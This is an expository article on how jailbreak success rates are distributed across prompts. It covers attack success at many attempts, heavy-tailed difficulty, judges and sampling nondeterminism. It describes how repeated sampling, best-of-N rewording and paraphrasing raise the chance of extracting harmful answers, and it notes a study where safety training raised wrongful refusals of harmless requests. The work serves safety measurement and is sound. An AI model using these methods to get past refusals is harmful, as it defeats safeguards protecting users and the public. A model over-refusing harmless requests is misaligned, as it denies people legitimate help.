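# How jailbreak success is distributed across prompts, and what the tails mean for risk

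## Background: attempts, prompts and success rates

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, harassment or making weapons. A jailbreak gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway, usually by changing the wording of the request or the text around it. Vassilev, in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies jailbreaks as misuse, in which a user deliberately gets around restrictions that the system's owner imposed to prevent harmful output.

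Researchers measure how vulnerable a model is to jailbreaks by sending it a set of harmful requests and reporting the percentage that succeed, called the attack success rate (ASR). Two models can both have an ASR of 30% but differ in which requests succeed. On model A, every request works about three times in ten, while on model B, three requests in ten work every time and the rest never do. If an attacker tries each request ten times, about 97% of the requests will succeed at least once on model A, compared with 30% on model B. The risk implied by a success rate therefore depends a lot on how success is spread across requests.

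### The requests researchers use

Jailbreak studies often use three collections of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 with images, so that different groups can evaluate their attacks and defences on the same test. AdvBench, released with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains about 500 short harmful instructions for testing whether one attack works across many requests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides 313 requests in six categories, chosen because leading models refuse them when asked plainly and a reader can check whether the answers are useful.

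Few studies use every prompt in a collection. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench are requests for much the same thing, so an average over the full set counts that request 24 times. Later studies often use a subset of 50 instructions with the near-duplicates removed.

### Why the same text gets different responses

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. Each token affects the ones after it, so an unlikely token near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

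Most commercial services can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make the response the same every time. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked a large Qwen model the same harmless biographical question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 had one token and 8 had another. He traced the cause to the server, which processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order gives a slightly different sum. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the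 number and version of the chips can also change a response.

Refusals vary in the same way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to each of four small models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Each response was labelled a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. At temperature 1.0 alone, the figure was 13% to 24%. At temperature 0 it was still 5% to 12%, though some of that came from inconsistent labelling of near-identical responses. Larsen's count includes changes between a refusal and a partial answer, so it overstates how often a refusal becomes full compliance. On that narrower point, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful responses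 to fixed prompts at every temperature tested.

### What a judge does

A judge decides whether each response counts as a violation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the judge as a function that takes the prompt and the response and returns 1 if the jailbreak succeeded or 0 if it failed. The judge may be a person but is more often a program, since a study can easily produce a million responses.

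The crudest program searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. A response that rambles or only translates the request therefore counts as a success. Other judges are language models with written instructions. The one in StrongREJECT first decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores the average of the two rescaled ratings, so a response that agrees to help but contains nothing useful also scores 0.

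Turning a score between 0 and 1 into a yes-or-no verdict requires a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the StrongREJECT judge and counts scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the same instructions to a different model and counts scores above 0.5 as harmful. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, to each of 50 AdvBench requests, without using a jailbreak. Phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes, while the model judge counted half. Apart from disagreeing about what success means, judges also make outright mistakes.

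### One prompt, many attempts

An attempt consists of sending the prompt once, sampling one response and having the judge mark it. The per-prompt success probability, *p*, is the chance that the mark is a 1. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a fixed text as the expected value of the mark over the model's distribution of responses, which amounts to the fraction of harmful responses in an endless run of attempts. The paper calls this the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. A single response is marked only as a success or a failure, so it isn't enough to determine *p*. The value of *p* also depends on the model, its settings and the judge.

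Now let an attacker try *k* times. Assume that *p* stays the same throughout and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Starting a fresh conversation each time comes close to this. The rest is short:

- One attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
- All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself *k* times, or (1 − p)^k.
- At least one succeeds in every other case, so the chance of a success within *k* attempts is **1 − (1 − p)^k**.

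With p = 0.01, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, however many attempts came before it. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, reaching about 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392.

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
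| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

When *p* is small, the chance that all *k* attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is very nearly e^(−pk). An attacker who makes 1/p attempts therefore always has about a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of succeeding at least once, and five times as many attempts raise that chance above 99%. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so on any single prompt with *p* above zero, that chance falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

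### Averaging over prompts

An evaluation has many prompts, each with its own *p*. The attack success rate at *k* attempts, ASR@k, is the average of the single-prompt formula over all *m* of them:

ASR@k = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

where pᵢ is the success probability of prompt number *i*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, write the same thing as an integral over the distribution of *p*, which is the more useful form when the prompts stand in for a larger population. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out: ASR@k is the fraction of goals the attacker reaches, and a goal reached on the last of 500 attacks counts the same as one reached on the first.

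At k = 1 the formula collapses to the plain average of the *p*'s. For larger *k* the average is not enough. Take 100 prompts with an average *p* of 0.01:

- If all 100 have p = 0.01, ASR@100 is 63%.
- If ten have p = 0.1 and the rest have p = 0, ASR@100 is 10%.
- If one has p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, ASR@100 is 1%.

ASR@1 is 1% in every case. For a given average success rate, concentrating success in a few prompts lowers ASR@k, because further attempts on a prompt that has already succeeded don't raise it.

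Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in real data. They ran two Llama 2 chat models on 100 harmful requests, sampling 49 responses to each request under each of 49 decoding settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 climbed as the temperature rose. The histograms of *p* show why. At higher temperatures, *p* fell for many prompts but rose from effectively zero to slightly above it for others. Those small gains barely move the average, but a *p* of 0.02 gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts.

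A success rate therefore means little without its *k*. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that rated a new attack as more effective than an established one, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses per request, while the 31% came from one response per request. The new attack may be more effective, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

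Angell and colleagues show how much measured success rates can depend on how responses are sampled. They sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, unaltered, to five models, and compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B it rose from 0.3%, a single request, to 17.9%, so more than four-fifths of the requests still produced nothing harmful in 10,000 tries. The comparison changes the temperature as well as the number of responses, so repetition may not account for all of the rise. Even so, it is hard to call these models safe based on the greedy results.

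### Two things called a prompt

Papers use "prompt" for whatever item they count successes on. Sometimes that item is a query, meaning one exact text, and only the response changes between attempts. Sometimes it is a harmful request that the attacker words differently at each attempt.

For a query, the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. A request adds a second source, because the attacker's method generates the wording before the model responds. The request's *p* is therefore the average *p* of all its possible wordings, weighted by how often the method produces each one. It depends on both the method and the model, so it is defined only for a specified method.

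A request might have ten equally likely wordings, one with p = 0.5 and nine with p = 0. The request's *p* is then 0.05. An attacker who draws a fresh wording for each of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 20 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because nine of the ten wordings never work. Both attackers have a 5% chance on the first attempt, so ASR@1 alone would not distinguish them.

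Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query can shift its *p* by several orders of magnitude. A low *p* for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request also have a low *p*.

The single-prompt formula also works for requests if the attacker draws each wording independently and in the same way. It fails when the attacker adapts to refusals, because *p* then changes between attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about their version of the formula.

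The main studies divide as follows:

| Study | Item that has a p | What changes between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Query | The response |
| Nguyen and colleagues, repeated-sampling experiment | Query | The response |
| Larsen | Query | The response, and in the pooled figures the temperature |
| Jones and colleagues | Query, with up to 100,000 queries for one request | The response |
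| Schaeffer and colleagues, jailbreaking data | Request (159 from HarmBench) | The wording and the response |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Request | The wording only |

The last row is a special case because HarmBench's standard measure assumes greedy decoding, with a fixed response to each query. Every query therefore has a *p* of exactly 0 or 1, and the success rate for a request is the share of its wordings that work. A query that yields harmful output once in 200 samples will normally count as 0.

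*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reported that when a request's wording changes at every attempt, average success rises predictably with the number of attempts, following a power law rather than the exponential of the single-prompt formula. This raised the question of what distribution of *p* could produce such a curve.

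## What "heavy-tailed" means for a success probability

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the power law to a "heavy tailed" distribution of *p*. The distribution can't be heavy-tailed in the usual statistical sense, because a probability can't be larger than 1.

A random quantity X has a heavy right tail if P(X > t), the chance that X exceeds t, falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, e^(λt) × P(X > t) is unbounded for every positive number λ. A simple example is the Pareto distribution, in which P(X > t) = t^(−b) for all t above 1, and a smaller b gives a heavier tail. With b = 1, the chance that X exceeds 100 is 1%, and the chance that it exceeds 1,000 is 0.1%. An exponential distribution with the same 1% chance of exceeding 100 has only a 10^(−20) chance of exceeding 1,000.

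A distribution can be heavy-tailed only if its variable can grow without limit. A success probability p cannot exceed 1, so P(p > t) is zero for t ≥ 1, and the distribution of p cannot be heavy-tailed.

### The number of attempts needed

If a prompt has success probability *p*, the expected number of attempts to a first success is 1/*p*, which grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The attacker always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − *p*, a third with probability (1 − *p*)^2, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1/*p*. The expected number is 2 for a prompt with *p* = 0.5 and 10,000 for a prompt with *p* = 0.0001. Prompts with *p* below 0.001 are almost indistinguishable on a scale from 0 to 1, but their expected numbers of attempts range from 1,000 upwards.

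Now suppose that the density of *p* near 0 behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant and *b* is the tail exponent. This is the condition Schaeffer and colleagues use. The distribution of 1/p follows in three steps:

- The wait 1/p is longer than t exactly when *p* is below 1/t.
- The share of prompts with *p* below 1/t is the integral of C·p^(b−1) from 0 to 1/t, which is (C/b)·(1/t)^b.
- So for large t, **P(1/p > t) ≈ (C/b)·t^(−b)**.

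This has the same form as the Pareto tail, so 1/p is heavy-tailed in the textbook sense for any positive *b*. The mean of 1/p over prompts, however, is infinite only if *b* is 1 or less, because the integrand near p = 0 is (1/p) × C·p^(b−1), or C·p^(b−2).

Any finite set of prompts with *p* above zero has a finite average wait. An infinite mean implies that this average does not converge as the set grows, because the hardest prompt dominates the total. With b = 0.4, the hardest prompt in a set ten times larger will typically take about 300 times as many attempts, and the average wait will be about 30 times longer.

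The mean wait can be infinite even when the distribution of *p* looks ordinary. If *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, half the prompts have an expected wait of less than two attempts, but the density at 0 is positive, so b = 1 and the mean wait across all prompts is infinite.

For text jailbreaks, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.256 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 0.492 (GPT-4o mini), all well below 1. The fits used at most 10,000 attempts per request, so they provide little information about values of *p* far below 1 in 10,000, and the infinite mean of 1/*p* is an extrapolation. The mean would be finite if *p* followed a log-normal distribution, as *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) proposes, although 1/*p* would still be heavy-tailed.

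### A worked example with the Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is often used to describe how *p* varies across prompts, because its values lie between 0 and 1 and its two parameters allow a wide range of shapes. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where α controls the behavior near 0 and β controls the behavior near 1. Prompts cluster near 0 if α is below 1, and near 1 if β is below 1. If both are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, and if both equal 1, it is flat. The mean is α/(α + β).

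Near p = 0, the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) is almost 1, so only p^(α−1) affects the shape of the density. The tail exponent *b* of a Beta distribution is therefore α.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, simulated 159 requests with α = 0.4 and β = 4 to check how well they could recover the two parameters from a limited number of attempts. The value of α is realistic, since Schaeffer and colleagues' fitted exponent for GPT-4o is 0.395. With these parameters the mean of *p* is 0.09, C is about 0.76, and P(1/p > t) is about 1.9 × t^(−0.4):

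| Expected attempts to first success | Share of requests that need more |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share by only about 60%. The median request has an expected wait of 26 attempts, but the mean wait across requests is infinite.

### The hard-prompt tail and the easy-prompt tail

The tail in this calculation is the hard-prompt tail, the many prompts with *p* near 0, and it determines how slowly ASR@k approaches 100%. If every prompt had p = 0.09, the mean of the Beta distribution above, ASR@k would reach 99% after 49 attempts, but under the Beta distribution itself it takes about 370,000. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that with a tail exponent of *b*, the gap between ASR@k and 100% eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−b).

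A smaller α therefore means that additional attempts reduce the share of requests that have not yet succeeded more slowly. Halving that share takes about 6 times as many attempts when α = 0.4, and 32 times as many when α = 0.2. Feng and colleagues' formula thus implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly.

Some models have no hard-prompt tail in the available data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of attempts, and that its average success rate rose faster than a power law. For other models, some requests might have a *p* of exactly 0, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. An ordinary Beta distribution cannot represent such a group, so Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed. ASR@k then levels off at 1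 − π as attempts increase.

The easy-prompt tail, at the other end, consists of the few prompts whose *p* is far above that of the rest. It determines how much of the single-attempt average, ASR@1, comes from those prompts, but it has little effect on ASR@k at large *k*.

Researchers call both of these "the tail", often without saying which they mean. Schaeffer et al. and Feng et al. mean the end near 0. Jones et al. mean the highest values of *p* in a large set of queries, and they argue that much of the risk in deployment often comes from these. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell et al. use the word in a third sense, for rare responses to a single query. A heavier tail near 0 makes it harder for an attacker to succeed on every request, whereas a heavier tail at the high end means that more queries are dangerous.

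*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests in the same set succeeded on nearly every attempt while a "long tail" of others rarely did, and that a single Beta distribution did not fit this pattern.

### Measuring concentration

Since *p* stops at 1, no power law can describe the easy-prompt tail all the way out. A simpler measure is concentration, the share of expected violations that come from the top 1% of prompts. If someone sends each of *m* prompts once, the expected number of violations is the sum of their *p*'s, so

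concentration = (sum of *p* over the 1% of prompts with the highest *p*) / (sum of *p* over all *m* prompts).

Economists measure income inequality in the same way, by the share of income that goes to the top 1% of earners. Concentration is 1% if all prompts have the same *p*, and it can't exceed 1% divided by ASR@1, because no prompt's *p* can be above 1. High concentration is therefore possible only when the average success rate is low. The top 1% of prompts can account for at most 2% of violations when ASR@1 is 50%, and at most 10% when it is 10%.

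Concentration and the hard-prompt tail can vary separately. A Beta distribution with α and β both equal to 0.4 has the same tail exponent as the earlier example, but it is U-shaped with a mean of 0.5, so many prompts succeed almost every time and the top 1% account for few of the violations. The reverse happens when 99% of prompts have p = 0.001 and the remaining 1% have p = 0.5. No prompt has an expected wait above 1,000 attempts, so there is no hard-prompt tail, but most of the violations come from that 1%.

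| Distribution of *p* | Concentration | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, α = 0.4, β = 0.4 | 2% | 50% | 92% | 97% | 98.7% |
| Beta, α = 0.4, β = 4 | 7% | 9% | 74% | 89% | 95.8% |
| 99% at 0.001, 1% at 0.5 | 83% | 0.6% | 10% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The last population looks by far the safest at one attempt per prompt but is the least safe at 10,000. Blocking the easiest 1% of its prompts would prevent 83% of the violations from single attempts, but almost all of the other 99% would still succeed for an attacker who tried each one 10,000 times.

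### Differences between prompts and luck within one prompt

All of these distributions describe heterogeneity, meaning that *p* differs from one prompt to another. Feng and colleagues' model separates this variation from the luck of each attempt on a given prompt. It draws a fixed *p* for each prompt from the Beta distribution, and every attempt on that prompt then succeeds independently with probability *p*.

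An evaluator can't distinguish the two with one attempt per request, but can begin to with a second. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 requests at random and about 90 succeed on the first attempt. If every request had p = 0.09, about 8 would succeed on both attempts. About 24 would under the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and 90 would if 9% of requests always worked and the rest never did.

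Making many attempts per request doesn't show how *p* varies across requests if the evaluator reports only whether any attempt succeeded. According to Nguyen and colleagues' model judge, 50% of requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. That result is equally consistent with every request having a *p* of about 0.007 and with half having a high *p* and the other half a *p* of zero. The number of successes on each request would distinguish these cases.

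Chance can also make identical prompts look different. Suppose every prompt has p = 0.01 and an evaluator makes 100 attempts on each. About 37% of the prompts will show no successes, and about 8% will show three or more. Taken at face value, the observed rates would suggest that some prompts are unbreakable and others are unusually easy. The 1% of prompts with the most successes would account for about 4% of all successes, although their true share is 1%.

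When the item is a harmful request, *p* also varies with the request's wording. To separate the variation across requests, wordings and responses, Biroli tested two Qwen models on 400 AdvBench requests, with 100 randomly perturbed versions of each request and 300 responses to each version. A Beta distribution fit the variation in *p* across versions of a single request well.

Biroli warns against confusing this Beta distribution with that of Feng and colleagues, which describes variation across requests. A request can have its own hard tail of versions that almost never work, even when its average *p* is fairly high. That tail matters only to an attacker who sends the same version more than once.

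## Why some prompts succeed far more often than others

Prompts differ widely in *p* even when nobody uses a jailbreak. The table gives the full results of Angell and colleagues' comparison of greedy and repeated sampling on the StrongREJECT requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
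| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Apart from Llama-3.2-1B, the models look almost equally safe from their greedy responses, but repeated sampling separates them. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples per request, Qwen gave at least one harmful response to 17% of requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 11%. After about 1,000 samples, the order reverses. Qwen must therefore have more requests with a *p* of around 1 in 100, while Llama-3.1-8B has more with a *p* between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. An attacker would do better against Qwen with 100 attempts per request, but better against Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000.

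Nguyen and colleagues also checked their repeated samples from Llama 2 7B by hand. They found at least one success for about 42% of the requests, fairly close to the half they got with a model judge. They treat the 42% as an informal figure because it depends on subjective judgement.

### Rewording a request

Some of the variation comes from wording. To measure the effect of non-adversarial rewording, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase the other four, which concerned biosecurity. They then estimated *p* for every version using importance sampling, which needs far fewer responses than brute-force sampling when harmful ones are rare. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated *p* was just under one in a million in the original wording and 0.19 in the most successful paraphrase. For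 Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding estimates were about one in eight million and 0.28.

Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to select an overestimate, so direct sampling is a useful check. For each request in the subset of 100, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. The effect is real, although a typical paraphrase would help an attacker less than the best of 25. Some paraphrases also soften the request a little. For example, one published paraphrase leaves out the user's statement that they want to trick a shop.

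Describing a request's difficulty with a single number is therefore misleading. Even if the other 24 paraphrases in the Phi-4 example never worked, an attacker who chose among the 25 at random would succeed with probability 0.19/25, or about 0.8%. That is roughly 8,000 times the *p* of the original wording.

The text around a request also affects whether a jailbreak succeeds. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, tested seven small open models on AdvBench, with and without a cautionary system prompt, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and several attacks. Even small changes of this kind shifted success rates by statistically significant amounts. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that robustness changed even when the harmful query and the jailbreak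 stayed fixed and only context unrelated to safety varied. Strictly speaking, then, *p* depends on everything the model reads before it responds.

### Item response theory

Psychologists use item response theory to analyse exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Applied to safety, the models are the test-takers, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer. In the two-parameter logistic version, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

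P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where:

- θ is the model's ability, meaning its general tendency to respond safely.
- *d* is the prompt's difficulty, the ability at which a model responds safely half the time. (The papers write *b*, which here stands for the tail exponent.)
- *a* is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how sharply the probability changes as ability passes *d*.

Here, difficulty (*d*) means how hard a prompt is for the model to resist. A prompt with a high *d* jailbreaks most models, so it is an easy prompt for an attacker.

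Take a prompt with d = 1 and a = 2, and a model with θ = 3. The exponent is −2 × (3 − 1) = −4, so P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or about 0.982, and *p* is the remaining 0.018. The table compares this prompt with another that has the same difficulty but a quarter of the discrimination:

| Model's ability θ | *p* when a = 2 | *p* when a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 62% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 12% | 38% |
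| 3 | 1.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 12% |

The first prompt succeeds more often on the weakest model, but the second succeeds over 300 times as often on the safest one. If the formula is right, prompts with low discrimination will tend to make up the easy-prompt tail of a very safe model, because improvements in general safety barely change how often they succeed.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this formula to 192 models and 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, though some of that spread is noise. When they split the models into two halves and fitted each separately, the 25 most discriminating AdvBench prompts in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a statistical prior that restrains extreme values raised this to 68%, and the reported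 results use that prior.

They also asked whether the benchmarks measure a single kind of safety. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

- Refusal strictness has HarmBench and two other collections of harmful requests at one end. At the other is OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.
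- Truthfulness links TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, another collection of harmful requests.
- Contextual harm links AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions.

The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but the third is less certain. In a separate fit to the individual prompts, two dimensions scored best on one standard criterion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks judged by phrase matching, so the factor they share may partly reflect the judging method. Still, a model's ability on AdvBench does not reliably predict its ability on HarmBench, although jailbreak studies often treat the two as interchangeable.

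This fit uses only one response per model and prompt, at temperature 0, so it can't distinguish a prompt that works half the time on a given model from one that always works on half of the models with the same ability. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, avoided this by running 40 trials for each combination of prompt and model, but their reference panel had only nine models.

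Neither approach is informative about the tails. Wang and colleagues kept only prompts to which at least one of the nine models responded safely in 20% to 80% of trials, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts that produced the same result on every model. The reason for this filtering is that when a prompt almost always or almost never works on the models tested, the results give very little information about its difficulty.

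### How much depends on the model

Wang and colleagues use the Rasch model, a simpler formula in which all prompts have the same discrimination. Prompts then rank in the same order on every model, and difficulty depends only on the prompt. When discriminations differ, the order can reverse between models, as it does in the table above. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, although the simpler formula scored better on seven under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

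Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that prompts within each of six benchmarks varied widely in discrimination, which is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The standard deviation of discrimination ranged from 46% of the mean on SimpleSafety to 97% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. They warn that the fitted values depend on the models tested and aren't intrinsic to the prompts.

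The most direct evidence comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), which compared near-identical models of one billion parameters. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, used 25 datasets, with three separate runs on each. Chang and colleagues then gave each of the resulting 75 models the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it did not refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 responses per prompt.

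Across prompts, the success rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data. We can convert these correlations into shares of the variation between prompts if we assume that a model's rate on each prompt is the sum of independent parts, some shared with other models and some not. About 78% of the variation is then common to all the models, 3% depends on the pretraining data, 17% on the particular run, and under 2% on the order of the safety training examples.

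The 78% is probably too high for models in general, since these all had the same architecture, size and safety training. It also applies mainly to prompts that succeed fairly often, because 20 responses aren't enough to distinguish a *p* of 0.01 from a *p* of 0.0001. The judge also mislabeled many refusals as non-refusals, and an audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed the same pattern, with higher agreement between models from the same run.

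The models' results are similar largely because some requests and some jailbreak templates work better than others. Part of the prompt set combines 300 requests with 91 templates, so Chang and colleagues could subtract the average effect of each request and template. This increased the difference in correlation between same-run and different-run pairs of models from 0.21 to 0.53, which means that which combinations work is much more specific to a run. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

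Chance during pretraining seems enough to produce these differences. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with the same data, in the same order and from the same starting values. The correlation among the three models was only 0.844, so slight differences in how the chips carried out the calculations changed which jailbreaks worked.

Results from larger models are more mixed. As Chang and colleagues note, Hughes and colleagues found that requests rank similarly in difficulty across models, though less so for one with extra defences. By contrast, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini reliably refused five of six chemical-synthesis requests from an earlier study, while GPT-5.6 Sol reliably refused only one. Six requests with four samples each are too few to support a general conclusion, but they show that a request one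 model reliably refuses can be near the boundary of refusal for another.

### Coverage of topics in safety training

Some prompts may work on many models because safety training covers their topics poorly. Success rates do vary by topic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts requests into 14 categories and finds that models declined about 95% of requests about violent crimes but 47% of those for specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice. The range can be wider within a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 92% of requests about violent crimes and 17% of those involving defamation. The figures for individual models are rough because the samples are small. GPT-4o's, for example, are based on 200 judged responses, or about 14 per category.

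The most vulnerable categories are also somewhat similar across models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success on HarmBench for seven models. Misinformation and cybercrime had the highest average success rates, and harassment and bullying had the lowest rate on every model.

These comparisons don't show that training coverage is the cause, because requests in different categories also differ in harmfulness, clarity and how hard they are to answer. Two experiments changed the coverage. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, took a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful and gave it 500 safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal activity. They removed any harassment examples that also involved weapons, and any illegal-activity examples that also involved misinformation.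 The resulting models were safer than the original on HarmBench as a whole and on the categories the filtering had removed.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found even broader transfer after training only on harmful political prompts. In the strongest configuration, the rate of unsafe behaviour on general safety benchmarks fell from 26% to 0.1%. But wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from the model refusing almost anything suspicious.

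Because training on one topic can affect others, gaps in coverage are a weaker explanation than they first appear. Chang and colleagues also found that models with identical safety data had different weak spots, so coverage can't be the whole explanation. A fuller test would vary the amount of training on each topic in steps and measure whether *p* changes with it.

Some evidence suggests how a prompt's topic could affect whether a model refuses it. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) examined three models of similar size and found internal signals for particular categories of harm alongside a general harm signal. The category signals could trigger refusals, but the strength of this effect varied by model.

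### Ambiguous and vague requests

A request is ambiguous when it closely resembles something harmless, or when the same information has both legitimate and harmful uses. *Safety for Whom?* tested the first case with 1,539 held-out pairs on each side of the boundary between harmful and harmless. Adding boundary examples to the training data cut refusals from 33% to 4% on the harmless side and from 92% to 88% on the harmful side. Harmful requests near the boundary therefore got through about 12% of the time instead of 8%, which suggests that resemblance to harmless requests raises *p*.

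The evidence is less direct for dual-use requests, which have both harmless and harmful uses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's method of training a model to keep its answer safe rather than make a yes-or-no decision about refusing. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model was safer than its earlier o3 model in every category, and some of the largest gains were on dual-use requests about illicit activity. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not account for the whole gain.

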